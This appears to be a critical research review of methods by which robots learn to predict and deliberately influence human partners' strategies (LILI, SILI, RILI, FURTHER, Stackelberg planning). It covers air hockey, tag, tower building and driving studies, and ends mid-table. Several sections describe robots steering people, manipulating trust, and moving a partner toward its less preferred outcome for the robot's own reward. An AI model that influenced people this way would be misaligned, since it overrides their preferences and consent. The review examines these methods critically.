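Nikolaidis and colleagues argue for mutual adaptation because a robot that always follows people can make the team perform badly when they lack information it has, while people who are always overruled may lose trust in the robot and stop using it. Teams perform better with their robot than with one that follows, and people trust it about as much. Anyone who keeps insisting can usually get their way.

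This is a reasonable defence when the robot knows better and the person doesn't much mind. The table study may well have been such a case, since a remark about the table's starting angle had encouraged the preference, but that also makes the study weak evidence about preferences people care about. The trust results vary in strength, too. The table study tested directly whether trust was worse by more than a set margin. The joystick study found only that a difference between groups of 16 and 17 was not significant, which doesn't show that trust was equal.

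People can also rate a robot as trustworthy and still wish it had gone the other way. In the repeated table task, trust rose among the people who had held out and seen the robot give in to them. The people who adapted had trusted it more from the start, and their ratings stayed about the same. This suggests that steering them did little damage to their trust, but not that they preferred the result.

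In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had 30 people guide a robot across a simulated frozen lake, then rank several ways it could intervene. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people ranked taking control without explanation last. They preferred a robot that stopped them and explained why, although explanations did not improve scores. In a second study with 28 new people, a robot that inferred each person's willingness to comply got the best scores, and 68% of those in the analysis ranked it first. Everyone in the game wanted to reach the same goal, so the rankings show how people like a robot to intervene, but not whether they would accept a different outcome from the one they chose.

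Trust is an even weaker safeguard if the robot takes it into account when planning. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) treats trust as a hidden state that the robot may deliberately change to increase the team's long-term reward. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) uses a model in which a person's trust equals the probability that they follow the robot's recommendation. On that definition, high trust shows only that the robot is succeeding in influencing the person. A better check would be to tell participants about the sensor or the heavy bottle afterwards and let them choose again, with a robot that would go along with either choice.

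Sometimes the robot can avoid the conflict. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) describes a planner that keeps open many ways of completing the robot's task. In its example, a person keeps placing objects along a diagonal, contrary to the plan. The robot changes its moves to accommodate the diagonal and still completes its task. The designer sets a separate threshold that determines how often the robot gives the person feedback.

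## Air hockey against an opponent who keeps changing

In the table and joystick studies, designers listed the ways of doing the task in advance and wrote the rule for how people switched between them. LILI learns both from experience, using its encoder and decoder. Its main test on real hardware was a game of air hockey between two robot arms, with one guarding a goal and the other, the striker, shooting at it. The striker aims left, down the middle or right, always away from where the other robot last blocked.

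Xie and colleagues motivate the method with a traffic example in which a robot car needs to slow the drivers behind it near roadworks. Drivers who have seen the car brake for no apparent reason will go around it next time, while drivers who trust it will stay behind. Over many commutes, the car does best if it first earns their trust and then slows down gradually near the roadworks. LILI models both the air hockey striker and these drivers as partners whose next strategy depends on what the robot did last.

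### Predicting the next strategy

In the general model, the partner's next strategy depends on both the current strategy and the last interaction. LILI's encoder uses only the robot's record of the last interaction, and outputs a single prediction:

zᵢ₊₁ = Enc(τᵢ).

Leaving out zᵢ is reasonable if it can be inferred from the record. In air hockey, the robot sees its own position and how far along the table the puck is, but not how far left or right. It also receives a penalty that grows with the sideways distance between its paddle and the puck. Changes in this penalty as the paddle moves should be enough to work out where the shot went.

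The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

J_rep = Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), with zᵢ = Enc(τᵢ₋₁).

J_rep adds up the log probabilities that the decoder gave to what actually happened. The outer sum runs over interactions i, starting with the second, and the inner sum runs over the moments t within each interaction.

Suppose the robot parks its paddle on the left and the decoder treats all three shots as equally likely. Its best forecast is a one-third probability of a block, which gives an average log-probability of about −0.64. If the embedding shows where the next shot is going, the decoder can be almost certain of the result, and the average rises towards 0. Training therefore favours embeddings that reveal the next shot.

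### Acting on the prediction

The robot's policy π(a | s, zᵢ) takes the embedding as an extra input, so the robot can respond differently to each predicted strategy. LILI learns this policy with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action. The policy's objective is to maximise

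Σᵢ γⁱ · 𝔼[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ],

where 𝔼 is the average over what could happen under the policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later interactions count for less. The robot adds up its reward over all future interactions, not just the current one.

The robot starts with random networks, an empty memory and a z made of zeros. It then repeats these steps:

1. Play interaction i using the policy and the current zᵢ, and store the record τᵢ in memory.
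2. Draw batches of consecutive pairs of interactions from memory. For each batch, adjust the critic to reduce its error, J_Q, and adjust the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
3. With the same batch, adjust the decoder to raise J_rep, and the encoder to lower J_Q − J_rep.
4. Pass τᵢ through the encoder to get zᵢ₊₁, and begin the next interaction.

Lowering J_Q − J_rep therefore trains the encoder to make both the decoder's predictions and the critic's estimates more accurate. The robot's reward shapes the embedding both through the decoder, which must predict it, and through the critic's gradient. In these experiments, the embedding was a list of eight numbers.

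### Trapping a target

Xie and colleagues use a simple pursuit game to show why influence emerges even though neither objective includes a term for it. The robot moves a point around a plane and has 50 steps to get as close as it can to a target hidden on a circle. Before the next round, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) clockwise if the point ended inside the circle, or counterclockwise if it ended outside. The robot never sees the target, so it must infer the target's position from its rewards, which increase as the point gets closer. The point starts each round off-centre, so it can reach some parts of the circle more quickly than others.

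Plain SAC cannot represent where the target is, so it learns to go to the centre of the circle every time. LILAC, an earlier latent method, did the same. It learns an embedding but assumes that the partner's strategy changes regardless of what the robot does.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of LILI "without influence", which maximises only the reward from the current round. This version reaches the target accurately but does not control which side of the circle it finishes on. The full version learns to alternate between stopping a little short and going a little too far, which makes the target step back and forth near the robot's starting point. In the Stanford AI Lab's animations of 25 consecutive rounds, the target stays trapped at the top of the circle.

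A made-up example shows why this is worthwhile. Suppose that finishing on the useful side lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 in this round but raises it by 0.5 in the next, because the target will be closer. Counting only the current round gives a loss of 0.1. The full version also counts the later gain, which is worth 0.45 with γ at 0.9, so the net gain is 0.35. Some earlier work on multi-agent learning added an explicit reward for influencing others. In LILI, the robot learns to influence its partner because it maximizes reward over later rounds too, and the partner reacts to the current one.

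The benefit of influencing the partner also depends on some of the partner's strategies being better for the robot than others. In simulated driving, the other car moves into whichever lane the robot last used to pass, and every lane is equally good for the robot. The full version did no better there than the version without influence.

Xie and colleagues ran two further tests on the circle game to see how much irregularity LILI can handle. In the first, the target's steps varied randomly, with a standard deviation as large as the average step. LILI's average reward fell from −0.72 to about −1.72, still far better than SAC's −5.05. In the second, the target responded to where the robot had finished in most of the last several rounds, and the encoder received the same number of rounds as input. LILI did well with three rounds (−0.90), but with eleven it did little better than SAC (−4.49 against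 −5.16). They argue that people usually react to a short history, which is plausible for a quick game but less so for someone who meets the same robot every day for months.

### Robot against robot

In air hockey, the goalkeeper earned 1 point for a block and another point if the shot had come to the left. The striker followed this rule:

| Last shot | Next shot if the puck ended up left of the goalkeeper | Next shot if it ended up right of the goalkeeper |
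|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
| Right | Middle | Left |

The striker never repeats a shot, so at most half its shots can go left. The goalkeeper can reach that maximum by always keeping its paddle slightly to the right of the puck, which makes the striker alternate between left and middle shots.

A goalkeeper that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. SAC learned to defend one half of the goal and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. LILI also drew 41% of the last 200 shots to the left, mostly by getting the striker to alternate between left and middle. Against the version without influence, the striker shot left, middle and right equally often. LILI's average reward per shot was 1.15 with influence and 1.0 without it.

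The steering modestly raised the share of left shots, from a third to 41%. If both versions blocked left shots equally well, this increase of about eight percentage points would add at most 0.08 to the average reward. The rest of the 0.15 difference would have to come from better blocking or positioning, or from chance. Most shots still went to the middle or right, so the goalkeeper's 91% comes mainly from anticipating shots rather than steering them.

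The paper won best paper at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. Popular accounts made the influence sound stronger. For example, Stanford HAI's *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020) describes the striker as "continually aiming exactly where the goalie robot is most likely to block".

### One human striker

Xie and colleagues then had an expert human take 40 shots at each of two trained goalkeepers, after ten minutes of practice. SAC blocked 18 shots (45%) and LILI blocked 29 (73%). This was the version of LILI without influence. They had meant to test the full version with people but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and a person's less accurate shots got past.

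The striker's rule suggests why the robot played this way. To control the next shot, the robot had to block off-centre so that the puck hit a particular side of its paddle, which left little margin for error. This may be why LILI could handle random variation in the circle game but not in a human's aim. A small miss reduces the reward only slightly in the circle game, but it can let in a goal in air hockey.

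The human also followed the same rule as the robot striker, aiming away from the last block. The test therefore shows that the learned policy can cope with human aim, but not that it can keep up with a person's changes in strategy. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the lab until mid-June 2020. They expected training against a less accurate robot to solve the problem. The paper contains no evidence that LILI influenced a person. Stanford HAI's article reports the human result without mentioning that it came from a different version of the goalkeeper.

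### How long the robot will hold out

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that LILI is still short-sighted because it discounts later rewards. They tested it in a game where two players each choose B or S. The players do best when they match, but one prefers to match on B and the other on S. LILI played the one who prefers B, against a simple learning program that started by choosing S. LILI's best plan was to keep choosing B and score nothing until the other player switched to B, but it often ended up choosing S instead.

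If matching on B is worth 2 to the robot and matching on S is worth 1, holding out for n rounds is worthwhile only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, the robot should wait no more than six rounds, and at 0.99 no more than 68. Raising γ further did not solve the problem, because learning became unstable as γ approached 1. Kim and colleagues' method, FURTHER, maximises average reward over the long run, so a temporary loss counts for almost nothing. It consistently got the other player to switch to B. In simulated sumo wrestling between two robots, it beat LILI 60.6% of the time.

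This is an improvement for the robot. But the other player in the B-and-S game also had a reward function, and FURTHER succeeded by moving that player to its less preferred outcome. The table-carrying robot gave way to a stubborn partner after two disagreements, whereas FURTHER's objective gives the robot no reason to give way as long as the partner will eventually change.

### Keeping the partner's strategy stable

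LILI has to learn how to respond to every strategy and how each interaction leads to the partner's next strategy. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest getting the partner to stop changing strategy, which makes learning much easier. They give the example of a volleyball landing between two teammates. If one of them clearly steps back each time, the other learns to go for the ball, and neither has to guess what the other will do.

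Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward:

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable, where R_stable = −d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁).

Here d is the distance between the last two embeddings, and β sets how much stability matters compared with the task. The policy receives both embeddings, since the reward depends on both. Wang and colleagues generally set β to 0.5. In a version of the circle game with three possible target positions, the robot learned to keep the target still whenever β was at least 0.4. It earned the most task reward with β between 0.4 and 0.8, and neglected the task when β was higher.

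Distances between embeddings turned out to be noisy. An embedding can shift a little, and the robot can be penalized for it, even when the partner hasn't changed. For most tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore made the encoder assign each interaction to one of a small number of categories. The penalty is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it stays the same.

They tested SILI in seven simulated tasks. In their circle games, the target stays put if the robot finishes outside the circle and jumps to a new position if the robot finishes inside. SILI learned to go slightly too far each time, which kept the target in place. In one version, the target would not stay at the two positions near the robot's start, but would stay at a third, farther away. The other methods without access to the target's position chased it between the two nearby positions, while SILI settled on the farther one.

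In the driving task, a slower car kept to the right if the robot had passed on the left early enough the time before. Otherwise, it tried to cut the robot off. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. Across the seven tasks, SILI generally did about as well as an "oracle" that knew the partner's true strategy.

SILI did better than the oracle in one task, where a speaker uses a code to tell the robot which of three places to go to. The code may change unless the robot takes a detour close to the speaker. The oracle is given the identity of the current code but still has to learn what the signals mean, which is hard when the code keeps changing. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI learned to take it after about 1,250, but soon stopped because it lowered the task reward in the short term.

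A long-term reward can be enough to produce influence, as in the trapping game, but the speaker task shows that a robot may fail to find the right behaviour if it has to get worse at the task first. SILI's extra reward gets it past that stage. However, the robot in the speaker task could see directly whether the code had changed, so the result isn't evidence of how well the learned embedding measures stability.

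SILI also needs a partner whose strategy can be stable. Wang and colleagues wrote each partner's rule so that some robot action would keep the strategy fixed, and in most tasks every strategy was equally good for the robot. They tested SILI only in simulation and leave open how a robot should stabilise a person's behaviour. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, noted that neither LILI nor SILI had yet worked with humans. Both methods also assume that all partners change strategy by the same rule. When the rule varies, they do little better than SAC, according to *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022). Sagheb and colleagues treat LILI as a special case of a model in which the rule can change.

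### A latent for a partner that wants nothing

The robot striker followed a table with six entries and had no reward function or preferences. LILI still learned an embedding good enough to block 91% of its shots, so a partner latent can work very well without representing a preference.

This is possible because neither the decoder's loss nor the critic's includes the partner's reward, so z need not encode it. As with the drivers who yield out of courtesy or fear, the robot doesn't need to distinguish a human striker who aims away from the last block to score from one who is only following the experiment's rule. The decoder also can't be used to find out whether the striker would rather play a different game, because it only predicts what will happen to the robot.

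FURTHER trains its decoder to predict the other agent's actions instead of the robot's rewards. The robot learns more about the partner's behaviour this way, but the loss still doesn't include the partner's reward.

In some tasks, z comes closer to representing something the partner wants. Wang and colleagues simulated a robot arm that must reach whichever of three places on a table its partner has chosen. The robot's reward depends on the partner's current choice, so z has to reveal it. But z doesn't have to reveal how the partner would rank the other two places, or a fourth that wasn't an option.

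The same task shows why it matters that the robot is trained only on its own reward. The partner keeps the same goal if the arm finishes above a certain height, and otherwise picks a new one. The robot learns to raise its arm because this makes the next goal easier to predict. Wang and colleagues compare this to a robot waiter that moves its arm away from the dish to avoid intimidating the diner. But the same reward would teach the waiter to loom over the dish if that stopped diners from changing their minds.

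The researchers evaluated these latents by measuring the robot's reward, its rate of blocks or collisions, and the strategies its partner ended up using. These measures are good tests of prediction and influence, but not of whether the latents capture the partner's preferences.

Robots can also influence people to learn what they want. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists learned strategies among current approaches to influencing people, but its own robots steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about their goals. Some of these robots compete with the person and can use what they learn to win.

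## Tag and tower building with people who change their rules

LILI and SILI can follow a partner who keeps changing strategy, as long as every partner changes it by the same rule. But different people follow different rules. Suppose a robot and a person each add a coloured block to their own tower, and the robot scores for matching the person's colour. After the robot picks green, one person picks green next time to help it, another avoids green, and a third works through the colours in order whatever the robot does. A robot that has learned only one rule will be wrong about at least two of them.

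RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) learns to represent the rule as well as the strategy. Parekh and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Parekh and Losey developed it further in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (journal version 2023).

### One code for the strategy, another for the rule

In the 2022 version, a single network reads the robot's records of the last four interactions and outputs the partner's next strategy. It has no separate variable for the partner's rule. The 2023 version divides the work between three networks:

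zᵢ = E_z(τᵢ)

pᵢ = E_p(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁, …, zᵢ₋ₘ₊₁)

ẑᵢ₊₁ = F(pᵢ, zᵢ, τᵢ)

The strategy encoder E_z turns the robot's record of an interaction, τᵢ, into an embedding z of what the partner did. The encoder E_p takes the last m strategies and outputs p, an embedding of how this partner moves from one strategy to the next. The predictor F uses z and p to predict the next strategy. For example, if someone has picked the first, second and third blocks in a row, p should encode that they are working along it, and F should predict the fourth. In the experiments, m was four, and z and p each had ten numbers.

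E_p takes the partner's strategies as input but not the robot's actions, so it may not be able to distinguish someone who copies a robot that keeps picking green from someone who just likes green. Parekh and Losey argue that z is already an embedding of the robot's records, and report that leaving out the actions works well in practice. But for p to distinguish these two people, z must also carry some information about what the robot did, so z can't be purely a description of the person.

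A decoder trains all three networks. It takes a strategy and the robot's own states and actions during an interaction, ξᵢ, and tries to reconstruct the rewards rᵢ that the robot received. LILI's decoder also predicted the robot's next states, but this one predicts only rewards. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

L_now = ‖ rᵢ − Dec(ξᵢ, zᵢ) ‖

L_next = ‖ rᵢ₊₁ − Dec(ξᵢ₊₁, ẑᵢ₊₁) ‖

L_reg = KL( N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) )

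L_now makes z informative about the interaction that has just happened. Like the puck's position in air hockey, the person's choice of block affects the robot's rewards, so z has to encode that choice for the decoder to get the rewards right. L_next also requires the decoder to get the rewards right, but from a strategy predicted before the interaction began. This term trains p, because the robot can't predict the next block of both a copier and an avoider without telling them apart.

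E_p and F each output a probability distribution rather than a single value, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large when the network is unsure. L_reg uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep these distributions close to a standard bell curve.

The robot's policy, π(a | s, z, p, σ), takes the uncertainty σ as input along with the predictions. Without σ, the policy could not distinguish a confident prediction of "far left" from a very uncertain one. The robot should go to the far left if the prediction is confident, but otherwise it does better to choose an action that works reasonably well for many strategies. The policy otherwise learns as LILI's does, so the robot can again learn to influence its partner without a separate term for influence.

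### Simulated partners who switch rules

Parekh and Losey first tested RILI in the circle game, where a hidden target followed one of four rules and had a 1% chance of switching rules after each round. RILI did about as well as an "oracle" that knew the target's position. In a harder version, each new partner moved around the circle by its own randomly chosen fixed step, so the robot met about 300 rules in 30,000 rounds. RILI still did well with the first five partners when the researchers switched off learning and brought them back.

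They also asked people online how they would evade the robot and turned the answers into four new rules. RILI's reward first fell under these rules, then recovered over the next 1,000 rounds. RILI can therefore learn unfamiliar rules, but few people would play that many rounds while it learned.

RILI stayed close to the oracle when partners had a 1% or 5% chance of switching rules, but fell behind at 20%. Its short memory helps to explain why. It holds four strategies, which contain three changes, and the robot is trying to predict a fourth. The chance that the partner follows the same rule for all four changes is only about 51% at a 20% switching rate, compared with 97% at a 1% rate.

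These comparisons don't show that p is responsible for the improvement. LILI predicts from the last interaction alone, so RILI might do better because it uses four. The comparisons omit the 2022 version of RILI, which would help separate the two explanations because it also uses four interactions but has no separate code for the rule. RILI detects a new rule only after the partner has started using it. It does not model how the robot's behaviour might cause the change, which the later two-timescale model of Sagheb and colleagues adds.

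### A guarantee about new partners

A robot that has worked well with N partners may not work well with the next one. Parekh and Losey address this with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on those it has seen ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Take the robot's cost to be its negative reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

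C_new ≤ C_seen + √( [ KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / 2N ).

C_seen is the average cost with the N partners the robot has met, and C_new is the expected cost across the population they came from. Q is the distribution over z and p that the trained networks output, and Q₀ is the standard normal distribution. The margin shrinks as the robot meets more partners and grows as Q moves further from Q₀.

The margin is large for realistic numbers of people. With 20 partners and δ = 0.05, it is at least 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the KL term is zero, which would mean that z and p contained no information about the partner. Reducing the minimum margin to 0.06 would take about 1,000 partners. Parekh and Losey are interested in small and mid-sized manufacturers, more than three-quarters of which have fewer than 20 employees.

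The bound also concerns only an average, so a robot can satisfy it while working smoothly with nine people and badly with a tenth. It holds only if the robot's weights stay fixed and the new people come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It gives no guarantee if a company tests a robot on its engineers and then gives it to warehouse staff. Even with the same staff, the distribution can change as people get used to the robot.

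The derivation also has a more technical problem. The standard result, as stated in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data and a loss between 0 and 1. It normally applies to a distribution over a model's weights. Parekh and Losey replace the weights with z and p. But training also fits the weights of the encoders and the policy to the same N partners, and the KL term does not account for this. The loss for a given z and p also depends on the trained policy, so the loss function is not fixed in advance. A related bound for autoencoders in *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models* (2024) requires independent data, which a robot that collects its own data may not have, and an extra assumption about how the latent distribution depends on its input. RILI's bound is therefore better treated as a plausible analogy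 than a proven guarantee.

Parekh and Losey tested the bound in the circle game. They trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 simulated partners and then measured its cost with 1,000 new ones. The cost was below the bound each time, and both fell as the number of training partners rose. They tested the full policy, although the derivation leaves out σ and assumes that the policy has no randomness. The result is encouraging, but a bound this loose is easy to satisfy, and the simulation was designed to draw new partners from the distribution the bound requires.

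### Tag with 22 people

The first study with people turned the circle game into tag. Between rounds, the player chose a hiding place on the circle. The robot, a point on the screen, started halfway between the centre and the top and had ten steps to reach the player without seeing where they were. The robot caught the player if it finished within half the circle's radius of them.

The study had 22 participants from the Virginia Tech community, who each played against both LILI and RILI. Both robots began with no training and kept learning from one player to the next, for 15,000 rounds each. RILI made 37% more catches than LILI. The robot starts in the upper half of the circle, so it benefits when people hide there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there more often against RILI than against LILI.

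Parekh and Losey take this as evidence that RILI influenced people, since players who ignored the robot would choose the upper half about 50% of the time. But the 22 people played 15,000 rounds in total, or about 680 each. If they all played roughly the same amount, the last 1,000 rounds came from only two people. Their habits might not be typical, so this is weak evidence that RILI can influence people in general.

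In early trials, players always fled to the point directly opposite the robot. To get more varied behaviour, the researchers also limited each move to a quarter of the circle in either direction. This made players easier to catch. From its best position, the robot can cover a sixth of the whole circle, but a third of the half-circle that a player can reach. Even if players move at random within the limit, a robot that has worked out where they were last time is therefore twice as likely to catch them as one that hasn't.

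The restriction also affects the comparison with LILI. If everyone runs to the opposite point, everyone is following the same rule, as LILI assumes. The study gives some evidence that RILI performs better when players differ, but the early trials suggest that without the restriction, people may differ less in this game than they did in the study. Parekh and colleagues had a similar worry about their 2022 study with people, so they assigned rules to the participants.

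### Building matching towers

In the second study, a person and a Fetch robot arm each chose one of five coloured blocks per round. The person chose first. The robot couldn't see the choice and learned about it only from its reward, which was higher when its gripper was closer to the matching block.

Learning this from scratch would have taken too long, so Parekh and Losey trained both methods beforehand on 10,000 interactions with a simulated partner. The partner switched between three rules:

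- a "competitive" rule, which picks the block farthest from the robot's last choice;
- a "collaborative" rule, which picks the same block as the robot's last choice;
- an "independent" rule, which cycles through the blocks and ignores the robot.

Eleven people then played 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for ten of them.

LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time, though people working with it chose that block in only 33.6% of rounds. The reward explains this, because it penalizes distance from the person's block. Suppose the blocks are one unit apart and the robot has no information about which one the person will pick. Its average distance from the person's block is 1.2 units if it goes to the middle, and 2 units if it goes to either end. In this simplified version, an end block is the best target only if the robot assigns at least a 50% probability to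 the person having chosen it. LILI was trained on three rules but could represent only one, so it probably never assigned an end block a probability that high. Choosing the middle limited its losses, but the study counted only exact matches.

RILI spread its choices much as the people working with it did. It chose the middle block 24% of the time, and they chose it 22% of the time.

People's choices also depended on which robot they had. Two participants followed the collaborative rule and copied the robot's last block. With LILI, both they and the robot ended up choosing the middle block. LILI matched these two participants most often because they had adapted to the robot, which wasn't adapting to them. RILI matched them even more often.

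The one person who did better with LILI seems to have changed patterns by accident. They cycled through the blocks with LILI, a pattern both robots had been trained on, but with RILI they started at the ends and moved inwards, which was new to both. This is a single case, but it fits Parekh and Losey's own warning that RILI may adapt slowly to people who behave unlike its simulated partners.

The researchers had asked everyone to decide on a pattern, stick to it throughout, and avoid random choices. This made the comparison between the two methods cleaner, but it meant the study tested whether RILI could recognise a person's rule within 30 rounds, not whether it could keep up with someone who changed their rule.

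There is also little sign that RILI steered anyone. The robot earned a bonus when people picked the block on their right, which was the easiest for its arm to reach. People working with RILI chose one of the two end blocks in 41% of rounds, close to the 40% expected if they chose evenly among all five blocks.

The 2022 study tested influence more directly. A robot pushed four blocks different distances across a table to get a person to build a particular tower, without telling them which one. Parekh and colleagues told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. Within 35 towers, a version called RILI-Transfer earned higher rewards than SILI in all three groups, although it had never trained with a partner who built from the ends in.

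RILI-Transfer adapts quickly because it retrains only the encoder and decoder, which model the partner, and keeps the policy fixed. It then picks the stored movement with the highest predicted reward with this person. SILI often left all four blocks at a similar distance, so people built towers at random. The result shows that RILI-Transfer can learn how a person responds to a given layout and use that knowledge. But the participants had been told how to respond to the layout and had no reason to care which tower they built, so the result is weak evidence about whether the robot could influence someone with their own preference.

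### Counting people or counting rounds

The reported statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. Parekh and Losey compared the two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs of measurements and checks whether they mostly favour one side. With n pairs, the test statistic Z is largest when every pair favours the same method:

Z_max = √( 3n(n + 1) / (4n + 2) ).

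This gives about 4.1 for 22 people and 2.9 for 11. Ignoring signs, the reported values are 12.8 for catches in tag and 3.9 for matching blocks. Neither value is possible with one pair per person, so the tests must have treated individual rounds as the pairs.

The 2022 study appears to have the same problem. Its test on the last five towers has 88 degrees of freedom, which matches counting every tower separately: 18 people built five towers each, and 90 towers minus two groups is 88. Counting each person once would give 16.

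Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes this kind of error, treating observations as independent when they are not. For example, thirty rounds with someone who always works along the row are not thirty separate pieces of evidence about people. The usual remedy, given in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, is to base conclusions about a group on the number of people tested.

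The tower result is still fairly good evidence after this correction, though much weaker than the reported p < .001. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would do better for at least ten of the 11 people about 1.2% of the time.

The tag result is harder to defend, because Parekh and Losey report totals across all the players. The robots also kept learning throughout the study, so there was only one RILI robot and one LILI robot. Neural networks start with random weights, and a lucky start could have affected every later game. Recruiting more players wouldn't solve this, because the researchers would need to repeat the training with several robots for each method.

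### The same goal, different rules

The tag players all wanted to escape, but some changed direction often to throw the robot off, while others moved steadily away from its last position. An accurate p would differ between these players even though they wanted the same thing. The drivers who yield out of courtesy or fear are the reverse case, because they would have the same p for different reasons. A code for someone's rule is therefore a poor guide to what they want.

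The names of the simulated rules can hide this. "Competitive" sounds like an attitude, but the rule is only to pick the block farthest from the robot's last choice. Someone who politely leaves the robot its favourite colour might make the same choice.

Reading z as a preference would be even more misleading. In tag, z can stand for a hiding place, and the robot earns more reward when that place is in the upper half of the circle. Suppose RILI did draw players there. A noisily rational model that treated hiding places as valuable to players for their own sake would infer that they liked the upper half, when they were trying to avoid being caught and the upper half made that harder. Better predictions would make RILI more able to work against what the players want.

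As with LILI, RILI's training does not encourage it to represent the player's goal, because the robot's rewards depend on where the player is, regardless of whether the player wants to be there.

Adding a hiding place to the game that the robot couldn't reach would show the difference. Anyone who wanted to escape would go straight to it, and a robot that had inferred this goal could predict the move before seeing it. RILI would have only z and p, learned from how players had moved around the circle and how those moves had affected its score, so it would have to see players start hiding before it could predict the move.

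## Merging into the same driver's lane many times

RILI can detect that a partner has started to follow a new rule, but it has no model of why the rule changed. When a robot car keeps merging in front of the same driver, the car's behavior is often why the driver's rule changes. For example, a move that makes the driver brake the first few times may stop working once the driver expects it.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether influence fades in this way. Their robot car treated every encounter as a separate *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best reply. The car was the leader, and it chose its actions by solving

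a_R* = argmax R_R(a_R, a_H*(a_R)), where a_H*(a_R) = argmax R_H(a_R, a_H).

Here a_R and a_H are the car's and the driver's action sequences, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards. For each plan, the car computes the response that would give the driver the highest reward, then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward given that response. The car's reward rose when the driver slowed down. The driver's reward rose with progress along the road, and a collision lowered both rewards.

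The planner uses game theory rather than a learned latent representation like those in LILI and RILI. It keeps no information between encounters, so it predicts that the driver will react to a merge the same way at the thirtieth encounter as at the first.

Forty-five people took part online and ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often at the last encounter than at the first on the highway and at the intersection. The change was not significant at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at the start. The in-person drivers got significantly farther along the road by the end in all three settings.

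The in-person drivers had practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so better steering probably doesn't explain the change. The in-person result also holds when each driver counts only once per setting, which can't be said of the RILI studies. But the study doesn't show what people learned. They may have learned to predict the merge, or that the car would avoid a crash, or just that yielding lost them points.

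### The same thing on real roads

Drivers also seem to treat real autonomous cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven ones. Most of the difference remained when they compared cut-ins at similar speeds. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), so drivers were not simply more reckless around them.

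They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or may have come to see a small gap as less risky because the car brakes so reliably. Both explanations could be true. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, which is too short to show how any one driver's habits developed.

In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes ahead of Waymo's self-driving cars at stop signs even without the right of way, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". Waymo has since experimented with making its cars "confidently assertive", according to Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*. In a driving simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people responded significantly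 differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that reacted to the driver.

### A rule that the robot can change

The 2025 framework from Sagheb and colleagues gives the robot a model of this process. It has a fast variable z for how the person is acting now, and a slow variable φ for the rule by which they choose their next strategy:

a_H = π_H(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

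The first line gives the person's action, and the other two give the next values of z and φ. Suppose a driver's rule is to slow down after the robot car merges in front of them. One merge changes z from "aggressive" to "defensive". After ten merges, the driver may lose patience and adopt a new rule of speeding up whenever the robot car edges over. This changes φ, and the equation for the next φ includes the robot's own actions.

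Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplifications of this model. The model reduces to the Stackelberg planner if z is the robot's own planned actions, the person can see them, and φ is dropped. The robot knows its own plans, so nothing is hidden and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The model reduces to LILI and RILI if φ is constant and the robot acts as though it will learn the true values of z and φ at the next step.

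| Method | Strategy z | Rule φ | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg planning | The robot's planned actions | Left out | None |
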